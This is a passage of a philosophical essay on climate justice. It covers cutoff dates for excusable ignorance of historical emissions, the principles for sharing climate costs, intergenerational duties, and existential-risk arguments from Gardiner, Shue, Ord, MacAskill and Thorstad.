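The Global Carbon Budget, a yearly scientific account of the world's emissions, can be used to calculate how much depends on the date. A summary of last year's edition, *2025 Global Carbon Budget* (2025), puts cumulative fossil emissions by the end of 2024 at 505 billion tonnes of carbon, or about 1,850 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide (each tonne of carbon makes about 3.66 tonnes of the gas). According to the Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026), the world will emit 38.2 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide this year, 0.4 per cent less than in 2025. Adding 2025 and 2026 brings the total to about 1,925 billion tonnes.

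The budget's yearly estimates add up to roughly 170 billion tonnes for the 1970s, 200 for the 1980s, 235 for the 1990s, 290 for the 2000s, 355 for the 2010s and 260 for 2020 to 2026. To find the share emitted after a given year, one adds up everything since the end of that year and divides by the total. For 1979:

(200 + 235 + 290 + 355 + 260) ÷ 1,925 = 1,340 ÷ 1,925 ≈ 70 per cent

| Ignorance ends with | Emitted since (billion tonnes) | Share that counts | Share excused |
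|---|---|---|---|
| 1965 | 1,560 | 81% | 19% |
| 1979 | 1,340 | 70% | 30% |
| 1990 | 1,115 | 58% | 42% |
| 2000 | 880 | 46% | 54% |

Moving the start date from 1990 back to 1979 adds 225 billion tonnes of CO2, or 12 per cent of all fossil fuel emissions to date. All the coal, oil and gas burned up to the end of 1965 accounts for only 19 per cent, because yearly emissions were much lower then. *Global CO2 emissions from fossil fuels are set to fall in 2026* (Ritchie and Rosado, 2026) shows that they rose from about 9 billion tonnes in 1960 to more than four times that today. The question of what Victorian mill owners could have known therefore concerns only a small share of total emissions.

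The share of emissions made since 1990 has grown a great deal since the debate began. In 1999, when Henry Shue published an influential defence of making polluters pay, emissions after 1990 were about a fifth of the total. Kingston, using figures up to 2008, wrote that more than half of all fossil emissions came before 1990. García-Portela, with data from about ten years later, put the pre-1990 share at 48.6 per cent. That share is now 42 per cent and is falling by almost one percentage point a year. At the present rate, emissions since 1990 will make up two-thirds of the total by about 2040.

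These figures leave out forest clearance and other changes in land use, which account for another 248 billion tonnes of carbon, a third of all human emissions. Much of that carbon was emitted long ago, so including it would increase the share of emissions excused under each date. Kingston notes that policy proposals usually leave out land use because its emissions are hard to measure.

The start date also affects how countries compare. Developed countries produced more than 90 per cent of fossil emissions between 1850 and 1970. Suppose one country emitted 70 tonnes before 1990 and 30 since, while another emitted 20 before and 80 since. If all their emissions count, they owe the same amount. If only emissions after 1990 count, the first owes 27 per cent of their joint bill and the second 73 per cent.

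### Whether the ignorance was excusable

Some critics deny that the early emitters were innocent. Zellentin (2015), in *Compensation for Historical Emissions and Excusable Ignorance*, defends compensation for emissions from the period of ignorance. In a passage that Butt quotes, she argues that there was some early indication that industry threatened the environment, and that industrialists could have known they were starting something they did not fully control and whose effects they could not foresee.

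This argument seems too broad. People in 1880 knew that smoke and polluted rivers did local damage, but that gave them no reason to suspect a change in the whole atmosphere. Kingston points out that even in 1950 fossil fuels supplied less than 1 per cent of the carbon that entered the air each year, and the rest came from plants and oceans. If general unease about industry made ignorance culpable, almost nobody who adopted a new technology would be innocent.

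The German-born philosopher Hans Jonas gave a more demanding account of ignorance in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979). He argued that modern technology has effects across the world and over centuries, while people's ability to predict those effects lags behind their power to cause them. People therefore have a duty in itself to learn what the effects will be, and their effort must match the scale of what they are doing. Jonas thought that when forecasts disagree and the stakes are very high, people should give more weight to the bad forecast, because they can make up for a missed benefit later but not for a catastrophe, and because nobody is entitled to gamble with everyone else's future. He accepted that those who give a warning may look foolish if people heed it, because the disaster then never comes.

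By this standard, the White House scientists' 1965 statement that harmful changes "may be" coming was reason enough to investigate. In 1979, Jonas's rule would have required governments to plan for the upper end of the Charney report's range. The rule is harder to apply when every option has a bad forecast. A government that proposed to give up coal in 1979 would have heard predictions of poverty and blackouts, and these were not foolish. Jonas's rule is strongest when one possible disaster is much larger than the others and cannot be undone.

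The political theorist Steve Vanderheiden calls the duty to find out an "obligation to know". He accepts that it has limits, since people can now look up far more than they could absorb. A person's ignorance is excusable if they have made a reasonable effort to learn what their actions do to others, and they must try harder when more is at stake. Some philosophers hold that people are to blame for not knowing only if they realised that they might be missing something important. Vanderheiden rejects this because it would reward people for deliberately avoiding the question. Someone who sees no reason to read climate news because they have always ignored it is still to blame for not knowing what it would have told them.

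He also argues that Bell and Caney confuse individuals with states. They ask what a reasonable person could have known, then use the answer to decide what states owe. States have scientists to advise them, and their decisions affect the emissions of millions of people, so they should have known much earlier than their citizens did.

However, a duty to inquire does not by itself create a duty to stop emitting, because someone who fails to look into a danger is responsible only for what they would have discovered. A government that had investigated thoroughly in 1957 would have learned that carbon dioxide was probably building up, but not that serious harm was likely. By 1979 it would have learned that too. The duty to inquire is therefore a good reason to move the date for governments from 1990 to 1979, which reduces the excused share from 42 to 30 per cent. It is a much weaker reason to choose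 any date before 1965.

Wündisch (2017), in *Greenhouse Gas Emissions and Individual Excusable Ignorance after 1990*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about private citizens, arguing that they, unlike governments, may be able to plead excusable ignorance after 1990 and even well into the future. He thinks this may apply even to highly educated people with almost unlimited access to the research, and he rejects the reply that they could have relied on expert testimony. His view is hard to accept if he means ignorance that emissions are dangerous, since any newspaper reader could have learned that after 1990, but it is more plausible for ignorance about the effects of particular acts. A woman who drives to work knows that traffic warms the planet, but she cannot easily find out whether her own journey harms anyone. Either way, the excuse does not extend to governments, which are the parties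 to climate treaties.

### Charging the innocent

Another reply is that early emitters should be held strictly liable, meaning that they should pay even if they were innocent. Shue, Stephen Gardiner and the economist Eric Neumayer have defended this view. Zellentin argues that those who infringe other people's rights have a duty to repair the damage, even if they are not to blame. She assigns this duty to states, because they exist partly to protect people from the unwanted effects of one another's conduct.

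Opponents think this is unjust. Caney calls it "extremely harsh" to charge people for what they could not have anticipated, and the philosopher Rudolf Schüssler compares it to holding a whole clan liable for what one member did. Bowman imagines that a villain has secretly wired a bomb to Jack's phone. When Jack presses "send", the bomb goes off and injures several people. Jack caused the injuries, but few people would think he should pay the hospital bills.

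Defenders of strict liability often point out that environmental law already uses it. Kingston replies that courts usually reserve it for dangerous or unusual activities, and burning coal was very ordinary. The law also normally gives people notice that they will have to pay for any damage. García-Portela argues that charging innocent people without such notice is wrong because they cannot plan their lives if they must pay bills they had no reason to expect. A chemical company that knows it must pay for any spill, whether or not it is at fault, can buy insurance, take extra care or leave the business. People who emitted in 1950 did not have that choice.

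The lack of notice is a good argument against surprising emitters with a bill, but the victims had no notice either. A farmer who loses his fields to the sea had plans too, and excusing the emitter does not undo his loss. Butt similarly says that somebody has to bear the cost, and that those who caused it should have to show why it ought to fall on someone else. The unfairness to innocent polluters might therefore justify reducing what they pay, but it does not justify leaving the whole loss with people who did nothing to cause it. It might be better for a third party to bear the cost than for either of them to do so.

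### Would they have emitted anyway?

In his own argument, Butt accepts that ignorance is normally an excuse but denies that it excuses industrial countries. People who learn that they have harmed someone by accident usually say they would never have done it had they known, but industrial countries cannot honestly say this. For much of the period they were conquering and exploiting other peoples, and it is hard to believe that concern for those peoples' descendants would have stopped them from burning coal. They also carried on emitting after they knew about climate change.

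Butt's main example is a company that makes a pesticide from either of two substances, choosing whichever is easier to buy. It learns that one of them makes people ill but keeps using both. The other substance, which every test had shown to be safe, later turns out to be just as harmful. The company is not to blame for the illnesses caused by the second substance. But Butt argues that it should still pay for them, because its continued use of the first shows that it would have used the second even if it had known of the harm. He claims only what the philosopher David Miller calls remedial responsibility, a duty to put a bad situation right that does not imply guilt or justify punishment. He also sets a high standard of proof, similar to a criminal court's "beyond reasonable doubt".

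Bowman goes further and claims that such emitters were morally responsible all along. He imagines a cook called Sarah whose soup gives off fumes that are slowly poisoning her neighbour. When she finds out, she keeps making it because she likes the taste. He thinks she owes compensation for all of the harm, including the harm she did before she knew, because her later choice shows what she cared about from the start. He compares her to the United States, where yearly greenhouse gas emissions rose by about 5 per cent between 1990 and 2012.

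Caney had already objected that this treats people as wrongdoers for something they did not do. Even if they would have acted badly, they never had a fair chance to act well, and he thinks that assuming the worst of them violates procedural justice. Bowman answers that historical emitters did cause the harm. He concedes that courts should not routinely guess what people would have done, but thinks this is a one-off case with unusually strong evidence.

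The evidence is weaker than it looks, because by 1990 industrial countries had already built their cities and power stations around fossil fuels. Their later conduct shows how hard it was to stop, not what they would have built if warned in 1900. Butt accepts this point and therefore relies on the colonial record as well. He also mentions a counterexample, the Montreal Protocol of 1987, in which governments agreed to restrict certain industrial gases soon after scientists found that they were destroying the ozone layer. Companies could find substitutes for those gases, while a country in 1900 had almost no substitute for coal. The lack of a substitute makes it very likely that the country would have kept burning coal despite a warning, but also less clear that doing so would have been wrong. The pesticide company, by contrast, had an alternative that seemed safe and had the same price. The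 argument is therefore strongest for the last few decades before 1990, when nuclear power and efficiency offered at least a partial alternative.

### Paying out of the benefits

People in industrial countries still live off the wealth that fossil fuels created, and under the beneficiary pays principle they should use some of it to deal with the damage. This duty does not depend on what past emitters knew. In the usual version, as García-Portela describes it, the duty arises because the beneficiaries' gains and the victims' losses come from the same source.

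The political theorist Edward Page distinguishes two forms of the principle. Wrongful enrichment is a gain from somebody's culpable act, as when an heir inherits a stolen painting. Unjust enrichment is a gain from an activity that unfairly harmed another party, even if nobody was culpable. If the emitters before 1990 were excusably ignorant, only unjust enrichment can apply to their emissions.

Gaining from an innocent harm may not create a debt. In Kingston's example, Beth marries Adam and breaks Henry's heart. She gains from the marriage that hurts him, but she does not owe him compensation. A shopkeeper who fairly takes a rival's customers does not owe the rival compensation either. In Schüssler's example, an earthquake exposes a seam of gold on a few people's land. The earthquake's victims should get help, but the money can come from national funds, and there is no special reason to take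 it from whoever found the gold.

Bell and Caney have each proposed a compromise in which the polluter pays principle determines who is liable, but polluters owe no more than they gained from their emissions. If a state's early emissions did 100 million dollars of damage and it gained 60 million from them, it would owe at most 60 million, and the remaining 40 million would have to come from another source. Bell argues that people who know they make mistakes should not want to profit from them, even from mistakes that nobody could blame them for. Caney imagines someone who steps on a patch of ground and unknowingly harms people on the other side of the world. He thinks making that person pay is no longer unfair if they also benefited from the step and pay no more than they gained.

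Kingston finds it hard to judge such a strange case. If people feel that the treader should pay, it may be because they picture the treader as better off than the victims. If the victims turned out to be much richer, the feeling might well disappear, which suggests that it depends on who is wealthier rather than on the benefit.

García-Portela also argues that if it is unfair to charge innocent polluters because it upsets plans they made in good faith, then it is unfair to charge innocent beneficiaries too. People in rich countries have built their lives around roads, hospitals and savings that came partly from old emissions. She concludes that nobody can consistently reject the polluter pays principle for this reason and adopt the beneficiary pays principle instead. She does not claim that upsetting people's plans is always wrong, and taxes on the rich routinely do it. She allows that the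 force of the complaint depends on how long people enjoyed the benefits before they learned of the harm. The complaint is now considerably weaker, since anyone under 36 was born, and made all their plans, after the first IPCC report.

Another argument treats the atmosphere as property. It can safely absorb only a limited amount of carbon dioxide, and early industrial countries used more than their share. Page compares their gains to interest on stolen money. Someone who unknowingly buys a stolen bicycle usually has to return it, so on this view ignorance would not entitle those countries to keep their gains.

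Kingston replies that the two kinds of ignorance differ. The buyer of the bicycle knows that it is valuable and is mistaken only about who owns it, whereas early emitters did not know that they were using a scarce resource. He compares them to someone whose machine happens to give off a strong radio signal. We would hardly say that this person has seized part of the radio spectrum. He adds that if everyone has an equal right to natural resources, the same claim applies to land, timber and minerals, which people also divided very unequally. He considers it arbitrary to demand repayment only for the atmosphere.

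Kingston therefore concludes that no backward-looking argument can divide the cost of remote emissions according to who produced them. By remote emissions he means those from people who were excusably ignorant or have since died. His case is persuasive for 1880 and fairly good for 1950. It is much weaker for the 1980s, when governments had the Charney report and many of today's older voters were already adults. He declines to say when the period of ignorance ended, though the date affects how much carbon his conclusion covers.

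### Regret without blame

García-Portela (2020) argues in *Moral Responsibility for Climate Change Loss and Damage* that even an innocent emitter may owe something other than money. She starts from a case made famous by the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. Nobody should punish him or make him bear the full cost as though he had been careless. But if he merely told the parents that he could not have known and drove off, they would be right to think he had behaved badly. He owes them an expression of regret, which a bystander does not owe in the same way.

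García-Portela separates being answerable for an act from being to blame for it. It makes no sense to ask a patient to justify failing an eye test, because the result does not reflect the patient's reasons. An agent is answerable for an act if the act reflects reasons the agent weighed or should have weighed, and if it also affects the agent's relations with others. She argues that industrial states meet both conditions, because they chose to build their economies on fossil fuels when there was at least some evidence of danger, and other people are suffering as a result. She concludes that these states should publicly acknowledge that people, not nature, caused the damage, express regret, support efforts to establish the truth, and guarantee that they will not repeat the harm.

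Her historical evidence is thin for the earlier years. She begins with Arrhenius in 1896, but he expected warming to be pleasant, so his work gave governments little reason to burn less coal. Her argument is stronger from the 1950s onwards. A guarantee of non-repetition also has practical force, because a state can keep it only by cutting its emissions, which is expensive. Without those cuts, the state would be expressing regret for something it is still doing.

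### Ability to pay and Caney's combined account

If neither polluters nor beneficiaries can fairly bear the cost of old emissions, that leaves those who can afford it, regardless of when the emissions occurred. Critics of this ability to pay principle object that it ignores history. Under it, a rich country that has always run on hydroelectric power would pay as much as an equally rich one that burned coal for two hundred years.

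Caney therefore combines the principles. He argues that people should bear the burden of the harm they have caused, unless this would push them below a decent standard of living. That leaves a remainder, which includes emissions from people who were excusably ignorant, emissions from the dead, and whatever the poor cannot bear without falling below that standard. The wealthy bear the remainder. History affects their shares through how they became rich, not how much they emitted, so those whose wealth came about unjustly bear more than those who acquired theirs fairly.

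Suppose the whole bill is 100 billion dollars and, for simplicity, that it divides in the same proportions as emissions. If the date is 1990, recent polluters owe 58 billion, minus whatever the poor are excused from paying, and 42 billion goes into the remainder. If the date is 1979, the figures are 70 billion and 30 billion. Moving the date changes why 12 billion dollars is owed, but it doesn't reduce the total.

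For many countries, the choice of date hardly changes who pays either. Butt observes that some states' responsibilities are "over-determined", because they emitted a great deal, still benefit from it and can easily afford to pay. The United States, Britain and Germany would owe large sums under any of the three principles. The date matters most for countries where the principles lead to different results. A country that burned coal heavily for a century and has since become poor would owe a great deal if all its past emissions counted, but little under Caney's account. A country that became rich only after 1990 would then take over part of that bill.

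## Arguments that the present generation has a special duty, 2001 to 2022

Under the three principles for sharing climate costs, people owe something because of what they did, what they gained or what they own. From 2001 onwards, several philosophers argued that people can also owe something because of when they live. On this view, the people who are alive while a danger can still be prevented are responsible for preventing it, whoever caused it.

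### Why generations cannot strike a bargain

Stephen Gardiner has argued since 2001 that climate change is not an ordinary tragedy of the commons, in which parties who share a resource each have a reason to overuse it. Suppose ten countries share a polluted sea. Cleaning up costs a country 3 and brings each of the ten a benefit of 1. If all ten clean up, each gains 10 and pays 3, so each is 7 better off. But a country that drops out saves 3 and loses only 1, so each would rather leave the work to the others. Countries can often solve this problem because they also need one another for trade and security. For example, they can agree to put a tariff on any country that cheats.

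In *A Perfect Moral Storm*, Gardiner (2006) describes a line of generations that never overlap, and calls their situation the pure intergenerational problem. Suppose each generation gains 3 by polluting, and every later generation loses 4 as a result. If all generations pollute, the first ends up 3 ahead, the second 1 behind, the third 5 behind and the fourth 9 behind. If none pollute, they all end up at zero. Every generation except the first would prefer that nobody polluted. Yet each does better by polluting when its turn comes, because it cannot undo the harm it inherited and the harm it causes falls on later generations. The fourth generation, for example, inherits a loss of 12 and can reduce it to 9 by polluting.

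The first generation has nothing to gain from a bargain to limit pollution, since nobody polluted before it. Once it has polluted, the second generation has lost the benefit that would have given it a reason to join. The fourth generation also can't fine the first, refuse to trade with it or return a favour. Generations that never meet can't build an institution to punish cheats, whereas countries could, although they have no world institution strong enough to do so now.

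The problem also grows as generations pass it on. During a delay, people build more power stations and roads around fossil fuels, which makes a later change more expensive. Emissions were rising by about 2 per cent a year when Gardiner wrote, and at that pace they grow by 22 per cent in ten years and 35 per cent in fifteen. If action now would end the harm with our great-grandchildren, inaction may extend it to two more generations. Gardiner also imagines a later generation so desperate that it must emit still more to survive, and so harms its own successors in self-defence. The generation that created this dilemma has then done a further wrong.

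Gardiner's *Accepting Collective Responsibility for the Future* applies the model to more than pollution. Each generation will tend to do too much that benefits itself but burdens later generations, and too little that requires sacrifice now for their benefit. Research into a danger eighty years away is an obvious candidate for neglect.

The commons model assumes that each government will always look after its citizens, including those not yet born. Gardiner thinks this assumption is so far-fetched that it arguably fails even a "laugh test". If governments mostly serve living voters, weak climate treaties suit the people who signed them and are not a case of countries foolishly hurting themselves. Gardiner suspects that the commons model is popular partly because complaining about other countries is more comfortable than admitting that the living are gaining at the expense of the unborn.

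Real generations overlap, which Gardiner says complicates the problem without solving it. The old have some reason to bargain with the young, because a worker of 25 can threaten to vote against a pensioner's benefits, but someone born in 2150 can't threaten anybody alive today. The model therefore fits slow dangers better than those that may strike within the lifetime of the people creating them.

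It also depends on what people want. If they care only about themselves, they will take only precautions that also benefit them, such as switching to solar power when it is cheaper than coal. Gardiner believes the more important cause is that many people do care about later generations, but markets and short election cycles give that concern almost no effect. He wants a global constitutional convention to design institutions that would act on it. In his account, individuals delegate to institutions the duties they cannot carry out alone. If an institution fails, the duty returns to those individuals, who must repair the institution or build another.

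### A game with later generations

Hauser, Rand and colleagues, in *Cooperating with the future* (Nature, 2014), tested how people behave when their choices can harm only strangers who come after them. Five players form a generation and share a pool of 100 units, from which each may take up to 20. The pool refills for the next five players if the total taken is 50 or less; otherwise every later generation gets nothing. After each generation there is an 80 per cent chance of another, so a game lasts five generations on average. A fair share is 10 units, so anyone who takes 20 doubles their pay, and the people who lose by it cannot respond.

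The researchers started 20 pools and let each player decide alone. About 68 per cent of the players took 10 units or fewer. Even so, only 4 of the 18 pools that went on to a second generation had refilled. Two were left in the third generation and none in the fourth.

These results show that a minority can stop the pool from refilling. Suppose each player independently has a 68 per cent chance of taking exactly 10 and otherwise takes 20. The pool refills only if all five take 10, which has a probability of 0.68⁵, or about 15 per cent.

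In another 20 games the five players voted on how much to take, and each received the middle vote. If the votes were 5, 10, 10, 20 and 20, each player took 10 and the pool refilled. All 20 pools survived in every generation. Voting worked partly because it required only three moderate players out of five. With 68 per cent moderates, the chance of at least three is about 81 per cent. Voting also changed people's choices. Players no longer had to fear that others would grab what they left, and the share of moderates rose to 88 per cent, which makes the chance of a moderate majority almost 99 per cent.

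Voting still saved far more pools than free choice had when the players could take only 40 or 30 units between them, or when a next generation was less likely to exist. It failed when it bound only some of the players. In that version, three players had to obey a vote among themselves, while the other two took what they liked. The researchers then simulated 10,000 pools from the players' decisions. After 15 generations, 84 per cent of the pools survived under full voting and 1.5 per cent under partial voting. Hauser and colleagues compare partial voting to the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty that bound only some countries.

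The game supports Gardiner's view that people care about the future but institutions waste that concern. But the players knew where the threshold was, and no company was paying to mislead them about it. No electorate knows its threshold that precisely. A real vote in one country also leaves other countries free to do as they like, as the vote in the partial version of the game left some players free. And no generation in the game could bind the next, so the vote had to succeed again in each generation.

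Later experiments tested other remedies. Lohse and Waichman (2020), in *The effects of contemporaneous peer punishment on cooperation with the future*, let players punish members of their own generation, which helped only in part. Chang, Kristensen and colleagues (2021), in *Having a stake in the future and perceived population density*, gave players a 50 per cent chance of inheriting the pool themselves. These players cooperated more, except when they also heard a recording of people chatting, perhaps because it suggested a crowd in which their own chance of benefiting was small. *Intergenerational sustainability is enhanced by taking the perspective of future generations* describes work by Kamijo and colleagues in which groups of three did better when one member was assigned to speak for people not yet born.

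### The last people able to act

In Gardiner's account, every generation faces the same temptation. Henry Shue argues that their duties differ, because some generations live when action can still prevent a disaster and others do not. In *The Pivotal Generation* (2021), he gives three reasons for thinking that people now alive are in that position on climate change. They inherited an energy system that steadily warms the planet. They are the first to understand what it does. They may also be the last who can act before some of the worst threats become much harder or impossible to stop.

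People born in 1990 might naturally complain that it is bad luck to have to replace the world's energy system when people born in 1890 did not. Shue replies in *Tackling Climate Change* (Ethics & International Affairs, 2019) that there is no "standard generational burden" to compare theirs with. The people of the 1940s had to fight the Nazis. Sharing that work with the people of the 1960s might seem fairer, but they could have helped only if the Nazis had still been in power by then, probably more firmly. Borrowing from the philosopher Brian Barry, Shue compares such a task to building an arch, which falls down without its keystone, whereas a partly built wall can be left for others to finish.

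For this reason Shue rejects any rule that is the same for every generation, including Rawls's principle of just savings. Rawls's principle treats help for the future as a contribution that people may set higher or lower. Shue says that doing less about climate change also makes later people's situation worse, because warming causes more warming. When white sea ice melts, for example, the dark water beneath absorbs more heat and melts more ice. The work a generation leaves undone is therefore larger when the next one takes it up.

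Shue has not always dismissed the complaint. In *Uncertainty as the Reason for Action* (2015), he conceded that it is unfair for the present generation to carry such a heavy burden, but insisted that people ought to act on a possible disaster when the losses would be massive, the danger is likely enough and the cost of prevention is not excessive. His concession seems right to me if we separate doing the work from bearing its cost, since the arch shows only that the work cannot wait.

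A government can borrow to pay for the work and let later taxpayers repay the loan. Britain made the last payment on its 1945 loan from the United States in 2006, so people born in the 1960s helped repay it. Since people in 2080 will benefit if the present generation succeeds, it is fair for them to pay part of the cost.

Another possible excuse is that later generations may be able to remove carbon dioxide from the air. Shue answers that the climate may pass a tipping point before they do, and that some changes would remain after the gas was removed.

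In an academic journal's symposium on the book, Hormio's *Who has a moral responsibility to slow climate change?* agrees with its conclusion but objects to its use of "we". Shue writes that choosing weak action now would be "more heartless" than anything earlier generations did, because they did not know. Hormio doubts that enough people know even today. Nearly everyone in rich countries has heard of climate change, but many do not know what a tipping point is, or that carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries. She argues that people cannot knowingly impose a risk whose nature they do not understand. She would confine the charge of political failure to politicians, fuel company executives and others whose positions required them to know. She also rejects Shue's remark that the public's "passivity and inattention" let the fuel companies dominate energy policy, because the companies worked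 hard to divert the public's attention.

Hormio's objection concerns blame and barely weakens the case for a forward-looking duty. She accepts that citizens of rich countries should build movements to remove the obstacles to action, and she does not think this is unfair, even to those who did no harm. A citizen who doesn't know how long carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere can quickly find out.

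Another difficulty is that the last chances to prevent particular harms keep passing. According to *The Pivotal Generation*, holding warming to 1.5°C required the world to cut its carbon dioxide emissions by about 45 per cent from their 2010 level by 2030. In 2026 fossil emissions are still close to their peak. People who miss one opportunity still have a duty to take the next, because the climate has many thresholds and warming continues until emissions reach net zero. The present generation is therefore pivotal for some harms and too late to prevent others, and later generations will be in the same position.

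### One in six per century

Shue's case rests on a danger that scientists can measure, while the Australian philosopher Toby Ord made a similar case for dangers that nobody has yet seen happen. In *The Precipice* (2020), he argued that humanity entered a period of exceptional danger with the first atomic bomb in 1945, because its power to destroy itself had outgrown its wisdom. He also estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects, in the hundred years after the book's publication.

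| Source of danger | Ord's estimate in 2020, for the next 100 years |
|---|---|
| AI that does not share human aims | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen dangers from human activity | 1 in 30 |
| Other foreseen dangers from human activity | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| All natural dangers together | 1 in 10,000 |
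| Total | 1 in 6 |

These figures are the 2020 judgements of one philosopher, Ord, who warned that each could easily be wrong by a factor of three. Only the figure for natural dangers, not those for engineered viruses or advanced AI, is supported by a long record. Our species has survived for about 3,000 centuries, which would have been almost impossible if nature had posed an extinction risk of even 1 per cent per century.

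If the risk per century is *r* and never changes, the chance of getting through *n* centuries is:

chance of survival = (1 − *r*)ⁿ

If the risk is one in six per century, the chance of avoiding it is 83 per cent over one century, 58 per cent over three and 48 per cent over four. The chance falls to one half after about 380 years (ln 0.5 ÷ ln (5/6) = 3.8 centuries) and is below 3 per cent after two thousand years.

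A lower but constant risk only postpones the end. At 1 per cent per century, the chance of survival halves about every 6,900 years. To have a good chance of lasting indefinitely, humanity must keep reducing the risk fast enough that the total over all future centuries stays bounded. If the risk starts at one in six and halves every century, the total never exceeds 1/3, so the chance of surviving for ever is at least two in three (about 70 per cent if the chances of surviving each century are multiplied together). Ord calls a state in which the risk is low and stays low "existential security", and he thinks the main task of people now alive is to reach it.

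By this arithmetic, each generation shares the responsibility, whoever caused the danger. If people leave the risk at one in six for another century before they begin to halve it, humanity's chance of lasting indefinitely falls from 70 to about 58 per cent, and their descendants cannot recover the loss. The temptation that Gardiner describes is strong here too. A risk of one in six per century is only about 5 per cent over thirty years, so each set of leaders can do nothing and probably see no catastrophe in their time.

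Ord wanted to avoid assigning blame because he feared it would divide people who need to cooperate. McLaughlin (2024), in *Existential Risk, Climate Change, and Nonideal Justice*, contrasts this with the literature on climate justice, where arguments about historical guilt are among the most prominent. He also disputes Ord's low estimate of the existential risk from climate change. Ord found it hard to see how even 13°C of warming could directly end humanity, since people could still grow crops in some places. McLaughlin replies that warming is much more likely to cause a catastrophe indirectly, for example through war, disease or the simultaneous collapse of several social systems. Ord does treat some dangers as making others worse, but estimating each danger separately can hide how much they interact.

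McLaughlin also explains why writers on climate justice rarely discuss extinction. They usually ask how to share the burden of staying within a safe limit, and if everyone did their part, the question of extinction would not arise. Since governments have persistently failed to do theirs, he thinks writers should now discuss it, above all when judging what protesters may do to resist. On this view, the young have a little of the power that Gardiner's later generations lack, because the protesters are alive at the same time as the people they accuse.

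### Whether this is the most influential time

Derek Parfit wrote in 2011 that people now live "during the hinge of history". The philosopher William MacAskill questioned this in a 2020 essay, *Are We Living at the Hinge of History?* He asked when a given amount of money or effort, spent directly, would do the most long-term good.

His first doubt is statistical. If humanity lasts a million years, or 10,000 centuries, one might, before looking at any evidence, give each century a 1 in 10,000 chance of being the most influential. Raising this century's chance to 50% would take evidence that is about 10,000 times more likely if this century is the most influential than if it is not. People also tend to think their own time is special, so their impressions are weak evidence.

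Ord answered that we should not start by assuming that every century is equally likely to be influential. Extinction in the year 3000 would leave no one to be influential in the year 4000, so early centuries are more likely to matter. MacAskill accepts that the present is unusual in some ways. If the world economy kept growing at 2 per cent a year for 10,000 years, output would multiply by about 10⁸⁶, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Growth this fast can therefore last for only a short period of history, and people alive today are living in it.

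His other doubt is whether people know enough yet. They understand the world better than people did a few centuries ago, and their successors will probably understand it better still. Someone in 1600 who tried to improve the distant future might have spent everything on spreading the religion they believed was true. Even the White House scientists of 1965, who had the physics right, did not propose burning less fuel. It may be wiser to save money for better-informed people to spend later.

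A fund of 1 million dollars saved at 3 per cent a year above inflation grows to about 19 million in a century. A 1 per cent chance each year that war, theft or bad trustees destroy it reduces the expected sum to about 7 million, and a one-in-six chance that nobody is left to spend it reduces that to just under 6 million. Saving would still do more good than spending 1 million now, if each dollar did as much good later.

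Saving would not help against a danger that may strike within the century, because a fund that matures in 2126 cannot stop a pandemic in 2060. Saving suits problems that can still be solved later, unlike Shue's arch. MacAskill's doubts are a good reason to put something aside for dangers nobody has thought of yet, but a weak reason to delay work on known ones.

A generation's duty to act does not depend on whether it ranks first. A lifeguard who sees a swimmer in trouble must go in, even if a colleague will face a bigger emergency next summer. MacAskill himself argued in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that protecting the long-term future is a key moral priority now.

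### If the danger never ends

The philosopher David Thorstad raised a different problem in 2022. He showed that a higher risk of extinction does not necessarily make reducing that risk more valuable, though many people assume it does.

Let *v* be the value of one century of human life, and let the risk in every century be *r*. If humanity survives this century, it gets *v* now, has a chance of 1 − *r* of another *v* in the next, and so on. These add up to *v* ÷ *r*. With a risk of one in six, a surviving humanity can expect six centuries' worth of value in total. Now suppose people remove a fraction *f* of this century's risk and change nothing afterwards. The chance that their effort makes the difference is *f* × *r*, so:

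expected gain = *f* × *r* × (*v* ÷ *r*) = *f* × *v*

A higher risk makes it more likely that the effort will save the world, but it also makes the saved world more likely to end soon afterwards, and the two effects cancel out. Even if people removed all of this century's risk, the expected gain would be one century's worth of value, whether the risk was one in six or one in a hundred.

Ord avoids this result because he expects the danger to be temporary. Suppose the risk falls to 1 in 10,000 per century after this century. Survival is then worth about 10,000 centuries, and removing a one in six risk now is worth about 1,667 centuries. But if the high risk lasts 20 centuries before it falls, removing that risk now is worth only about 53 centuries. Schmidt and Barrett call the belief in a short dangerous period controversial, and the case for giving enormous weight to the distant future depends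 on that belief.

Thorstad's argument is a good reason to prefer lasting reductions in risk to temporary ones. Halving a one in six risk for this century alone is worth half a century of value, while halving it in every century is worth six centuries, twelve times as much. A generation cannot force later ones to be careful, as Gardiner's model shows, but it can leave them laws, inspectors and habits that make carelessness harder. Schmidt and Barrett suggest aiming for institutions that are good at improving themselves, since nobody can design the right ones for distant centuries.

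One century's worth of value is still substantial, because it includes the lives of billions of people, many already born. Most of what they could reasonably ask of today's adults does not depend on what happens in the year 5000.

### What distant people can claim

The arguments of Ord, MacAskill and Thorstad are mainly about how much good an action does. Floris (2026), in *Intergenerational moral inequality and the long-term future*, asks instead what the living owe to distant people themselves. He imagines that people now alive could pay to limit the effects of climate change on those who will live in two thousand years, but spend the money on trivial benefits for themselves. A century later, another generation solves the problem, and the distant people come to no harm.

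Floris thinks the first generation still wronged those distant people when it made its choice, because it ignored their claims. If he is right, a generation can't excuse its neglect by hoping that its successors will clean up, even when they do. To explain how anyone can wrong people who don't exist yet, he compares them to the dead, whose wishes the living can respect or ignore. He calls distant people "expected persons", meaning people with a sufficient probability of existing, and he thinks this is enough to give them some rights now.

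Floris thinks that, all else being equal, the rights of living people come before those of future people, because an actual person has a higher moral status than an expected one. But a future person's strong claim can still outweigh a living person's weak one. For example, the interest of people in the distant future in a habitable planet outweighs a trivial comfort today. Floris therefore rejects the view that effects on the far future matter more than anything else about present actions, but holds that respecting future people's rights should be a key moral priority.

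The argument depends heavily on how likely future people must be to exist before a generation can wrong them. If Ord's 2020 estimate of existential risk, one in six per century, held for two thousand years, the chance that anyone would still be alive would be under 3 per cent. If that chance is too low for people that far off to be wronged, a generation that makes the world more dangerous also reduces the number of people it can wrong, which is hard to accept. The problem is much smaller for people who will live in 2100, whose existence is likely on almost any estimate.

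## Blaming living cohorts for climate change, 2019 to 2026

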